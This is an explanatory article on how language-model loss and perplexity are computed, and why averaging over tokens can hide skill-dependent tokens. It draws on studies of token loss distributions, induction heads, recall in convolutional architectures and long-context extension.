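# Why average token loss can hide the tokens that carry a language model's skill

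## How a language model's loss is computed and averaged

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text and test it by measuring how well it predicts text it was not trained on. The usual measure is the average loss over a whole text, or perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale. Lower values mean better predictions.

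Average loss summarizes a model's predictions over a whole text in one number, weighting every token equally. Most of a text can be predicted without the skill an evaluator cares about. Completing a common word, for example, doesn't require understanding the argument around it. Two models can therefore have the same average loss but differ widely in how well they use, say, a fact from forty pages earlier.

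### Tokens and training

A model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these chunks. The standard way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The algorithm starts with single bytes, the units in which a computer stores text (an unaccented English letter takes one). It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "t" followed by "he" is the most frequent pair, "the" becomes a token. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), tokens averaged four to five characters in the English texts given to four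 models.

In next-token prediction, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next at each position, and these probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as worked solutions to problems or good replies to users' requests.

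### Token loss, average loss and perplexity

The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 for a token that got probability 1, 0.69 nats for one that got 0.5, and 4.6 nats for one that got 0.01. Dividing nats by ln 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits. The loss in bits is the length of the code needed to store that token for someone who has the same model.

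Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so the sum of the token losses is the negative logarithm of the probability of the passage. The average loss divides that sum by the number of tokens N:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here x_i is the token at position i and x_{<i} is everything before it. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

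$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perfect predictor has perplexity 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has perplexity 100,000. In an example from the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, a model assigns probability 0.25 to every correct token, so its average loss is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and its perplexity is 4. He warns against taking literally the common description of this model as "choosing among four options". A model that gives probability 1 to half of the correct tokens and 1/16 to the other half also has perplexity 4, though it never faced four equal options. Perplexity is a geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, so it does not show how much they vary.

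Average loss also depends on how evaluators split the text. A model can take in only so much text at once, so they cut a long text into windows. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores the large version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate windows of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with windows that overlap by half, which give nearly every token at least 512 tokens of context. The same model's average loss therefore differs by 0.17 nats per token between the two methods.

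### Entropy and the loss that no model can remove

Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is at one position:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Unlike loss, entropy does not depend on which token actually came next. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.99 to "Sydney" and 0.01 to "Canberra". Its entropy is 0.06 nats because it is nearly certain, but its loss on the true continuation, "Canberra", is 4.6 nats.

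Mean entropy and mean loss can still agree over a long text if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all the cases where it gives a token 70%, the token appears 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) derive this equality in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* and warn that a model can be perfectly calibrated even if it has learned almost nothing, because it can ignore the context and always output the overall frequency of each token. In practice, the match is fairly good for base models. At long context lengths, Scheibner and colleagues found that mean entropy and mean loss were close in three of their four models, while the fourth, Qwen3 8B, was more confident than its losses warranted. Later changes to a base model can make the two diverge. Each modification tested in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) lowered the entropy of the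 model's output and raised its loss.

Some loss would remain even for a perfect model, because writers have real choices. Nothing in the opening line of a story determines the heroine's name. The average loss (here an average over all the text a source might produce) splits into two parts:

$$L = \text{irreducible loss} + \text{reducible loss}$$

The irreducible loss is the average entropy of the true next-token distribution. The reducible loss is the average gap between that distribution and the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Since nobody knows the true distribution, researchers estimate the irreducible loss from curves in which loss falls towards a constant as model size increases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted such curves to 77 public models and 98 small ones of their own, and used a constant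 of 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

It is debatable whether the constant is above zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to its training runs; one left a substantial irreducible loss and the other almost none. It argues that in any finite collection of text, a long enough context may determine nearly everything. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at a context of about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, though the loss on poetry did seem to level off. What counts as irreducible therefore depends on how much context the model has, and intuition is not enough to identify it for single tokens.

 

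*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that it is impossible to tell from a model's loss on one word how much is inherent in the text and how much is the model's failing, without asking people what they would have expected. A high-loss token is one to which the model gave low probability. It may be a token that no skill would help predict, or it may be a skill-dependent token, which a model with the right skill would have predicted well. The literature often calls both kinds "hard".

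### Comparing models that cut text differently

Loss per token is a fair comparison only between models that share a tokenizer. Liu and colleagues give a 40-byte English sentence that ordinary byte-pair encoding cuts into 13 tokens. Their method, SuperBPE, cuts the same sentence into 7, because it lets tokens run across spaces, so that "by the way" can be a single token. If a model using each tokenizer gives the sentence a hypothetical total loss of 26 nats, the two models assign it the same probability. But the model with 13 tokens has an average loss of 2.0 nats per token and a perplexity of 7.4, while the model with 7 tokens has an average loss of 3.7 and a perplexity of 41.

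The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text, either characters or bytes. Bits per byte is the common choice:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Both invented models come out at 0.94 bits per byte, as they should.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, though many papers say it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A neutral measure would have given all of them the same score, but on English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. The tokenizer has already turned common strings into single tokens, so even blind guessing over its vocabulary favours ordinary English. Bits per byte is still a sound way to compare how briefly each combination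 of model and tokenizer encodes a text.

Loss per byte can also be misleading when comparing languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin one takes one, so the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another and get a lower loss per byte, even if the model is no better at predicting it.

### The average as a sum over groups

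Now sort the tokens of a text into groups, so that every token falls into exactly one. The average loss is each group's share of the tokens times the group's mean loss, added up:

$$L = \sum_{g} s_g L_g$$

Here s_g is the share of tokens in group g, and L_g is their mean loss. In an example with invented numbers, two models with the same tokenizer read the same text. Of its tokens, 80% are easy, 15% are unpredictable for any model, and 5% depend on a skill.

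| Group | Share of tokens | Mean loss, A | Mean loss, B | Contribution, A | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.240 | 0.140 |
| Unpredictable | 15% | 5 | 5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Skill-dependent | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| All tokens | 100% | | | 1.015 | 1.015 |

Both models have an average loss of 1.015 nats, a perplexity of about 2.76. But on the skill-dependent tokens, A gives the right token a typical probability of 0.61 (e to the power −0.5), compared with 0.08 for B.

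The gap widens when an answer needs several such tokens in a row, because the probabilities multiply. Five of these tokens at their mean loss total 2.5 nats for A and 12.5 for B, so A gives the whole answer a probability of about 8%, and B about 4 in a million. These are probabilities of one exact wording, not of answering correctly, but a 22,000-fold difference is still large, and the average loss doesn't show it.

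In the example, easy tokens make up most of the text but contribute only 24% of A's loss and 14% of B's, while the unpredictable tokens, at 15% of the text, contribute 74% in both. The common explanation that easy or frequent tokens "dominate" the average is therefore true of easy tokens only in their number. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit text from many sources, gives a similar explanation, with frequent strings "dominating subtler differences" elsewhere. Loss can be similarly concentrated in real text. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that a small number of extreme tokens dominated perplexity on program code.

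B's average loss hides its weakness because there are 16 easy tokens for every skill-dependent one, so an improvement of 0.125 nats on each easy token offsets a deterioration of 2 nats on each skill-dependent token. The probability B gave the correct token rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on easy tokens and fell from 0.61 to 0.08 on skill-dependent ones. Without the improvement on easy tokens, B's average loss would have risen by 0.1 nats to 1.115, a perplexity of 3.05. An evaluator would have noticed that rise, though it is smaller than the 0.17 nats GPT-2 gained from overlapping windows, but the average would not have shown that the skill-dependent tokens were the ones that got worse.

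Trained models show the same kind of trade-off. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained small models on the same data with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens and computed the loss word by word. With the largest vocabulary, the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words was about 0.1 nats lower than with the smallest. The loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, which cuts a rare word's typical probability to about a ninth. The overall average loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136, because the frequent words made up nearly 75% of both the count and the total loss. Frequent words can contribute this much loss because they are not always easy to predict, and a common word can appear where the model gave it a low probability.

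Liu and colleagues report a case close to the invented one. They trained two models of 8 billion parameters with the same amount of compute, one using ordinary byte-pair encoding and the other using SuperBPE. Their final losses were nearly equal, at 0.7465 bits per byte for the ordinary model and a slightly worse 0.7482 for the SuperBPE model. But the SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 benchmark tasks, against 39.8% for the other, and made fewer predictions with very high or very low loss. When the researchers left out only the tokens for "the", "of" and "to", the SuperBPE model had the lower loss by 0.02 bits per byte. They suggest that benchmarks tend to score tokens that are hard to predict, where the SuperBPE model did better. That remains a conjecture, because the models differed in tokenizer as well as in the spread of their losses, and the tokenizer may have helped on the tasks in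 other ways; the largest gains came on multiple-choice questions.

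## Which tokens make up the average

The labels in the invented example (easy, unpredictable and skill-dependent) were assumed. Nobody has such labels for real text, so researchers group tokens by things they can measure, such as the size of the loss, its trend during training, or whether the token repeats an earlier phrase.

### How loss is spread over tokens

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens added little to the mean, most of which came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits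 (3.5 to 6.9 nats), meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

One token with a loss of 7 bits adds as much to the total as 70 tokens with a loss of 0.1 bits each. Michaud and colleagues did not estimate how much of the loss on these high-loss tokens is irreducible.

Once a model has a skill, its loss on the tokens that need it can be close to zero, so looking only at high-loss tokens can miss them. Michaud and colleagues found signs of skills among the many low-loss tokens. They took 10,000 tokens on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats and computed the gradient for each, which measures how a small change to each parameter would change the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that two predictions made by the same part of the network should depend on the same parameters. Many, but not all,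 of the 400 clusters made sense. In one of them, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. Keeping only this model's high-loss tokens would have excluded those predictions, even though a model that couldn't count would have failed on them.

### Entropy in generated reasoning

Entropy is skewed as well, at least in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, analysed 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The tokens that contributed most were mainly transition words such as "wait" and "but".

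This result concerns entropy in generated reasoning, not loss on ordinary text. The models generated the tokens themselves, so there was no independent text to score them against. They are also no longer base models, so their mean entropy need not track their mean loss. In both measurements, a minority of tokens determines the mean. Whether the high-entropy tokens, which researchers call forking tokens, also determine the answer is a separate question.

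The average can also hide differences between whole chains of reasoning. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues compared 512 answers per problem that the model Qwen3-14B wrote for AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Neither the average entropy over all tokens nor the average over the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy separated high-quality answers from low-quality ones, but the sum of entropy over those highest-entropy tokens did.

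Length may explain much of this. The score is formally defined as a sum over the top 0.5% of tokens in each answer, so a longer answer has more tokens in the sum. Li and colleagues also used the score to choose a fifth of a fine-tuning set for an 8-billion-parameter base model. The model averaged 31.3% on seven sets of mathematics problems when trained on the highest-scoring examples, 29.1% with the longest ones and 23.9% with a random fifth. Choosing by length alone gave more than two thirds of the score's gain over random choice. The score adds something to length, but its results are weaker evidence that a few high-entropy tokens matter than the comparison of averages and sums suggests.

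### Which tokens improve during training

Average loss can fall even when some tokens aren't getting easier to predict. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, followed individual tokens through the training of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. At intervals during training, they scored each model on 102,350 tokens from Project Gutenberg books.

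A straight line was fitted to each token's perplexity over time, divided by its starting perplexity. If the slope was statistically significant (p < 0.05), the token was improving when the line sloped down and getting worse when it sloped up. A token was "stagnated" if it met neither condition and its first and last perplexity were both within 5% of its average over the period. These rules classified only about 60% of tokens, because the perplexity of the rest fluctuated too much.

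As training went on, the share of stagnated tokens grew and the other two shares shrank. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training were also flat in larger models, while those that had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. Most stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners, punctuation and continuations of words. Xia and colleagues describe them as "already learned". That is plausible for function words, but the rule tests only whether the perplexity changed, so it would also label a token stuck at a high loss as stagnated. Rho-1, a later training method, also sorts tokens by how their loss changes.

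More surprisingly, predictions of some tokens got worse while overall perplexity was falling. Larger models' predictions of some tokens that had got worse in the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at first and then improved. Xia and colleagues looked at parts of speech and positions in the text but could not work out what these tokens had in common.

Their other main result supports using average loss to compare models. At equal perplexity on held-out text, models of different sizes had similar losses on the same groups of tokens, with few exceptions. The models also did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark, with two solved examples in each prompt.

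This result may differ from the invented example, in which two models had the same average and very different skills, because the OPT models shared their data, tokenizer and training method and appear to have learned things in much the same order. In that case the average measures how far a model has progressed through that order, so it also predicts the model's losses on particular groups of tokens. Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship could be weaker between models with different data or architectures.

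Even within the family, they found text that broke the pattern. They generated it by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model, which favours words to which only the small model gives high probability. The text was grammatical but odd. One sentence, for example, begins "Fortunately" and goes on to say that the day wasn't that great. Perplexity on this text rose with model size, so the models differed in more than how far along they were.

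### Abrupt changes under a smooth curve

Average loss usually falls smoothly as models of the same kind get larger. For the six smaller Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cut it by about 17%. The seventh and largest model didn't fit the curve. The researchers proposed that this smooth decline could be the sum of many abrupt drops.

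In their model, predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Each is either learned or not, and each token depends on just one of them. The share of tokens that need skill number k is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose the loss on a skill's tokens is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model learns the most common skills first, because they reduce the average most. After n skills, the average loss is the familiar sum over groups:

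$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the gap between the loss and *a* shrinks smoothly as a power law in model size.

Learning skill k lowers the average loss by (b − a) times p_k, so learning a rare skill changes the average very little. With α = 0.083, learning the hundredth skill lowers the average by about 1/147 as much as learning the first, although the loss on the tokens that depend on each skill falls by the same amount.

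Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. For each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built the problem to meet the model's assumptions.

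In real text, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual cases as tokens that depend on many skills at once. They concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size. Their clusters of low-loss tokens give the theory rough support at best. The cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. A gradual improvement on a small group of tokens is just as hard to see in the average as a sharp one.

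### Tokens that repeat something earlier

Completing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text is one skill common enough to show up in the average loss. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, a reader can guess that "Dursley" will follow. A model that can do this is using the earlier text rather than something it memorized in training.

Comparing the loss at different positions gives a first measure of how well a model uses earlier text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 Transformer language models during training. They compared the average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, in contexts of 512 tokens. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to around 0.4 nats, and it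 stayed there for the rest of training.

During the same period, the models developed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Single-layer models can't form induction heads, and they never gained much advantage at the 500th token. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models, the advantage shrank a great deal. Their evidence for large models was only correlational.

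As expected, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The same new skill lowered the loss on one token and raised it on another, and the average showed only the net change.

This change made a visible bump in the average loss curve. Olsson and colleagues contrast it with skills such as arithmetic, whose emergence they say would be "microscopic on the loss curve". For example, if one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic and the loss on those tokens falls by 5 nats, the average falls by 0.0005 nats.

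Xia and colleagues, by contrast, saw no sudden transitions in OPT. The two results are compatible because the token trends that Xia and colleagues report start no earlier than 10% of the way through training (30 billion tokens), long after the change that Olsson and colleagues saw.

The 0.4-nat advantage was about the same for models of many sizes, even though larger models had lower losses overall, so a larger model's lead over a smaller one was about as big at the 50th token as at the 500th. Comparing positions is a rather crude measure of skill. It mixes all the tokens that occur at a position, and because it is a difference, it can rise when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, as Olsson and colleagues saw when they removed other components from small models. It also can't show how well a model uses text thousands of tokens back.

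A more direct approach is to pick out the repeated phrases. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Zoology* to find out why some architectures that need less computation than Transformers had higher perplexity. Transformers use attention, which compares each token with every earlier one and takes information from those that seem relevant, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. These alternatives mostly used gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens according to weights fixed in training and then multiply the result by a transformed version of the input. Earlier papers had reported that these designs could match attention.

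Arora and colleagues trained 17 models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and separated one group of tokens in the Pile's validation text from all the others. The group consisted of tokens completing a pair of neighbouring tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text, but at most 1,250 times in the training data. This limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize. The group made up 6.4% of tokens. The table gives the perplexities on both sets of tokens for the models with about 360 million parameters.

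| Architecture | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Long convolution, no gating | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

RWKV is close to the invented example, in which a model's average hides a weakness. On repeated rare pairs, it gave the right token a typical probability of 26%, compared with 51% for the attention model. But it was slightly better on the other 93.6% of tokens, and its overall perplexity was only 0.35 higher. Size alone didn't close the gap with attention. On the repeated rare pairs, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity (2.41) than a Hyena model 20 times as large (3.43).

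To calculate how much of the overall gap came from repeated pairs, Arora and colleagues multiplied the gap in loss on those tokens by their share of the text and divided by the overall gap in loss:

$$\text{portion of the gap} = \frac{s_{\text{repeat}} \, \Delta L_{\text{repeat}}}{\Delta L}$$

The reported average of 82% is approximate, and individual models range from 40% to 100%. For RWKV, the formula gives about 115%, because the model did better than attention on the other tokens, but the table lists 100%. For the Hyena model above, the published perplexities and a 6.4% share give about 65%, but the table lists 98.2%. The main finding holds despite these discrepancies, since all the lower-compute models did much worse than attention on repeated pairs, and the gated ones came close to it elsewhere.

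Arora and colleagues also modified a simple convolutional model, giving fewer than 10% of its layers a mechanism that acted only on repeated pairs. The modified model outperformed the attention model on the Pile. This makes it likely that the convolutional models had done badly on repeated pairs because they lacked the ability to look up an earlier association.

Their rule only roughly identifies tokens that depend on recall. It misses cases where the earlier mention used a synonym, and it includes some tokens that a model could guess from grammar or general knowledge. *Just read twice* (2024), a later paper about recurrent models, used the same division on 3.3 million tokens of the Pile. For one comparison, it counted only repeats at least 1,024 tokens apart, which excludes cases where a model needs to look back only a sentence or two.

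### When two texts differ by one word

If a few tokens carry a skill, most of the change in perplexity from altering those tokens should come from the tokens themselves. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026), by Prins, Punzo and colleagues, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few "pivotal" words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They put both sentences into a single prompt, labelling the first as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical, and then swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. A model that detects the error should have a higher perplexity on the wrongly labelled prompt, and the difference should come mostly from "herself" and "himself".

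They tried this on four base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and five tasks. The pivotal words had more influence than other words, but on most tasks they accounted for at most about 50% of the change. The exception was DUST, a set of ambiguous sentences, where they sometimes accounted for all of it. The share they explained was also unrelated to how often the model preferred the correctly labelled prompt. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on cues other than the linguistically relevant ones.

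The 50% figure is less informative than it looks. The score averages the pivotal words' shares of the total change, then subtracts the median share of all the tokens in the prompt. Each pair in the grammar and stereotype tasks has two pivotal words, one from each sentence. Their shares can't add up to more than 100%, so their average can't exceed 50%. Unless the median is well away from zero, the score on these tasks would be about 50% even if the pivotal words accounted for all of the change. In a check with nonsense words, where one real word should have accounted for nearly all of the change, the score peaked at about 60%.

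They measured the change in the inverse of each token's probability, rather than in its logarithm, because they wanted very improbable words to stand out. If a word's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the inverse rises by 50, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 raises it by only 9. Log loss rises by 0.7 nats in the first case and 2.2 in the second. We therefore can't tell from their result what fraction of a difference in average loss the pivotal words would explain.

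Changing one word alters the predictions for the words after it, even in a model that understands the sentence perfectly. In several tasks, part of the change fell on the final full stop, which may mean that the model had predicted that the sentence would continue. Scoring only the pivotal word would miss that part of the change, but scoring the whole sentence would mix it with changes unrelated to the skill.

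## Why low perplexity on a long document does not show that a model uses it

Developers have extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from GPT-2's 1,024 tokens to 100,000 and beyond. For some time, many of them used low perplexity on long books as evidence that the longer windows worked. But a model that ignores almost all of a 100,000-token text can get nearly the same perplexity as one that uses all of it, so a low score does not show that the model uses the whole text.

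A model can usually predict the next token about as well from the last few hundred or few thousand tokens as from the whole text. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a book depend on something more than 4,000 tokens back, and a model without access to it has a loss 3 nats higher on each. Its average loss rises by 0.03 nats, which raises a perplexity of 6 to 6.18. The model could offset that increase by predicting ordinary sentences slightly better. LongPPL, a variant of perplexity, avoids this dilution by scoring only the tokens that distant text makes easier to predict.

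### How much distant text lowers the average

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) studied an LSTM, a kind of network common before Transformers, and found that it made effective use of only about 200 tokens of context. The order of nearby words affected its predictions much more than the order of words further back.

Three years later, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which had a window of 8,192 tokens. The model was scored on about 220,000 tokens from old books, with varying amounts of preceding text. Perplexity stopped improving at around 2,000 tokens of preceding text. Shuffling the words in up to 6,000 tokens of distant text, or replacing them with unrelated text, had no notable effect on perplexity.

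Some tokens did benefit from longer context. About 22,000 of the scored tokens, a tenth of the total, had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the model's perplexity on this group kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10.

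Later models benefit more from distant text, but the average gain is still modest. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens of context, and that a large share of tokens benefited. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024), Lu, Yan and colleagues extended the context window of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, from 4,096 to 32,000 tokens. Their best version's perplexity on books fell from 6.32 at a length of 4,000 tokens to 5.79 at 32,000. This is a gain of 0.09 nats per token, about half of what GPT-2 gained on Wikipedia articles from overlapping windows. The gain on mathematical text was larger, at 0.16 nats.

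### Low perplexity from recent text alone

Some methods for handling long inputs make a model rely mainly on recent text by design, and their perplexity stays low. One of them is ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) introduced in *Train Short, Test Long*. Attention computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

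$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)$$

Here q_i · k_j measures how relevant the token at position j is to the prediction at position i, and m sets how steep the penalty is. A Transformer runs several attention units, called heads, in parallel, each with its own m. With eight heads, m ranges from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a token 1,000 positions back, the penalty is 500 in the steepest head and 3.9 in the shallowest. Because the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, even the shallowest head gives that token only about 1/50 of the weight of an equally relevant token at the current position. At 2,000 positions back, the fraction is about 1/2,500.

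Press and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on passages of 1,024 tokens. On passages of 2,048 tokens, it matched the perplexity of a model that used an older position method and was trained on passages of that length. Perplexity was lowest at around twice the training length, and performance remained strong at 10,000 tokens. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, attribute this to the penalty on attention to distant tokens. The model predicts mostly from recent text however long the input is, so its perplexity is unlikely to rise.

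StreamingLLM, which Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, goes further and discards the distant text. It keeps only the first four tokens of the input and the most recent ones, typically a thousand or two. It keeps the first four because attention weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and trained models put the surplus weight on the first few tokens.

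The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity was 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60, so the content of those first tokens hardly mattered.

With this method, several models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens, though Xiao and colleagues say that it does not extend the context window. Keeping more text in memory didn't help much. On a larger set of books, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.73 with 512 tokens in memory, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. Keeping eight times as much text lowered its average loss by 0.01 nats per token.

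### Tests that need distant text

Researchers test whether a model can use distant text by asking questions it can't answer without that text. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, they hide a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model to repeat it. In a similar test from LongEval, the model reads a long list of labels, each paired with a value, and has to give the value for one label. Some of RULER's 13 tasks use several needles, and others require the model to follow a chain of facts through the text or combine information from many places. These tasks are artificial, but the model can't work out the answer from nearby words.

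LongBench is closer to ordinary use. Its tasks include answering questions about one or several documents, summarizing, and completing code. But its inputs average only about 7,500 tokens, so it is a weak test of a very long window. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the original Llama 2, with its 4,096-token window, scored 32.9 on LongBench, and the best version with a longer window scored 35.3.

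### Decline within the context limit

Most current attempts to lengthen a model's context window change rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama and many other models use to represent word order. RoPE rotates parts of each token's internal representation by an angle proportional to the token's position, some parts quickly and others slowly. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. Beyond the training length, the slow rotations reach angles that never occurred in training, and predictions break down. Position interpolation, also called linear scaling, divides every position by a constant so that a longer text fits within the range used in training.

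Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues compared several such changes in *Giraffe* (2023). They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, which has a window of 2,048 tokens, on passages of 4,096 tokens. They computed perplexity only on the last 256 tokens of each text, so tokens near the beginning, which have little context, didn't affect the result. They also tested the models on a version of the LongEval lines test.

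Perplexity clearly showed where a model stopped working altogether. The original LLaMA's perplexity rose from 3.79 at 2,000 tokens to 9,022 at 4,000. Perplexity was much less informative within the range a model could handle, as the results for three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA show.

| Position method | Perplexity at 4,000 tokens | Perplexity at 8,000 tokens | Lines correct at 4,200 tokens | Lines correct at 7,100 tokens |
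|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, factor 4 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 56% | 36% |
| Interpolation, factor 16 | 3.66 | 3.97 | 56% | 40% |
| Truncated basis | 3.46 | 3.78 | 18% | 4% |

With a factor of 4, the loss rose by only 0.035 nats while accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Another table in *Giraffe* gives higher accuracies (86% and 64%) for what appears to be the same model, but a similar decline.

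The truncated basis, which keeps the fast rotations and replaces the slow ones with constants, had the lowest perplexity at every length up to 8,000 tokens but was by far the worst at retrieval. It did better on questions about Wikipedia articles in which Pal and colleagues had changed the numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory. At 3,800 tokens, it got 73% of these questions right, and interpolation with a factor of 4 got 72%. At 7,500 tokens, the truncated basis got 46% and interpolation got 62%. How well a model can use its context therefore depends partly on the task.

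Perplexity tracked accuracy more closely for the model with a factor of 16. Its perplexity rose to 5.43 at 16,000 tokens and 98 at 32,000, while its accuracy on the altered articles fell from 73% at 3,800 tokens to 68% at 15,000 and 18% at 32,000. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say that they measured perplexity on only one collection of documents.

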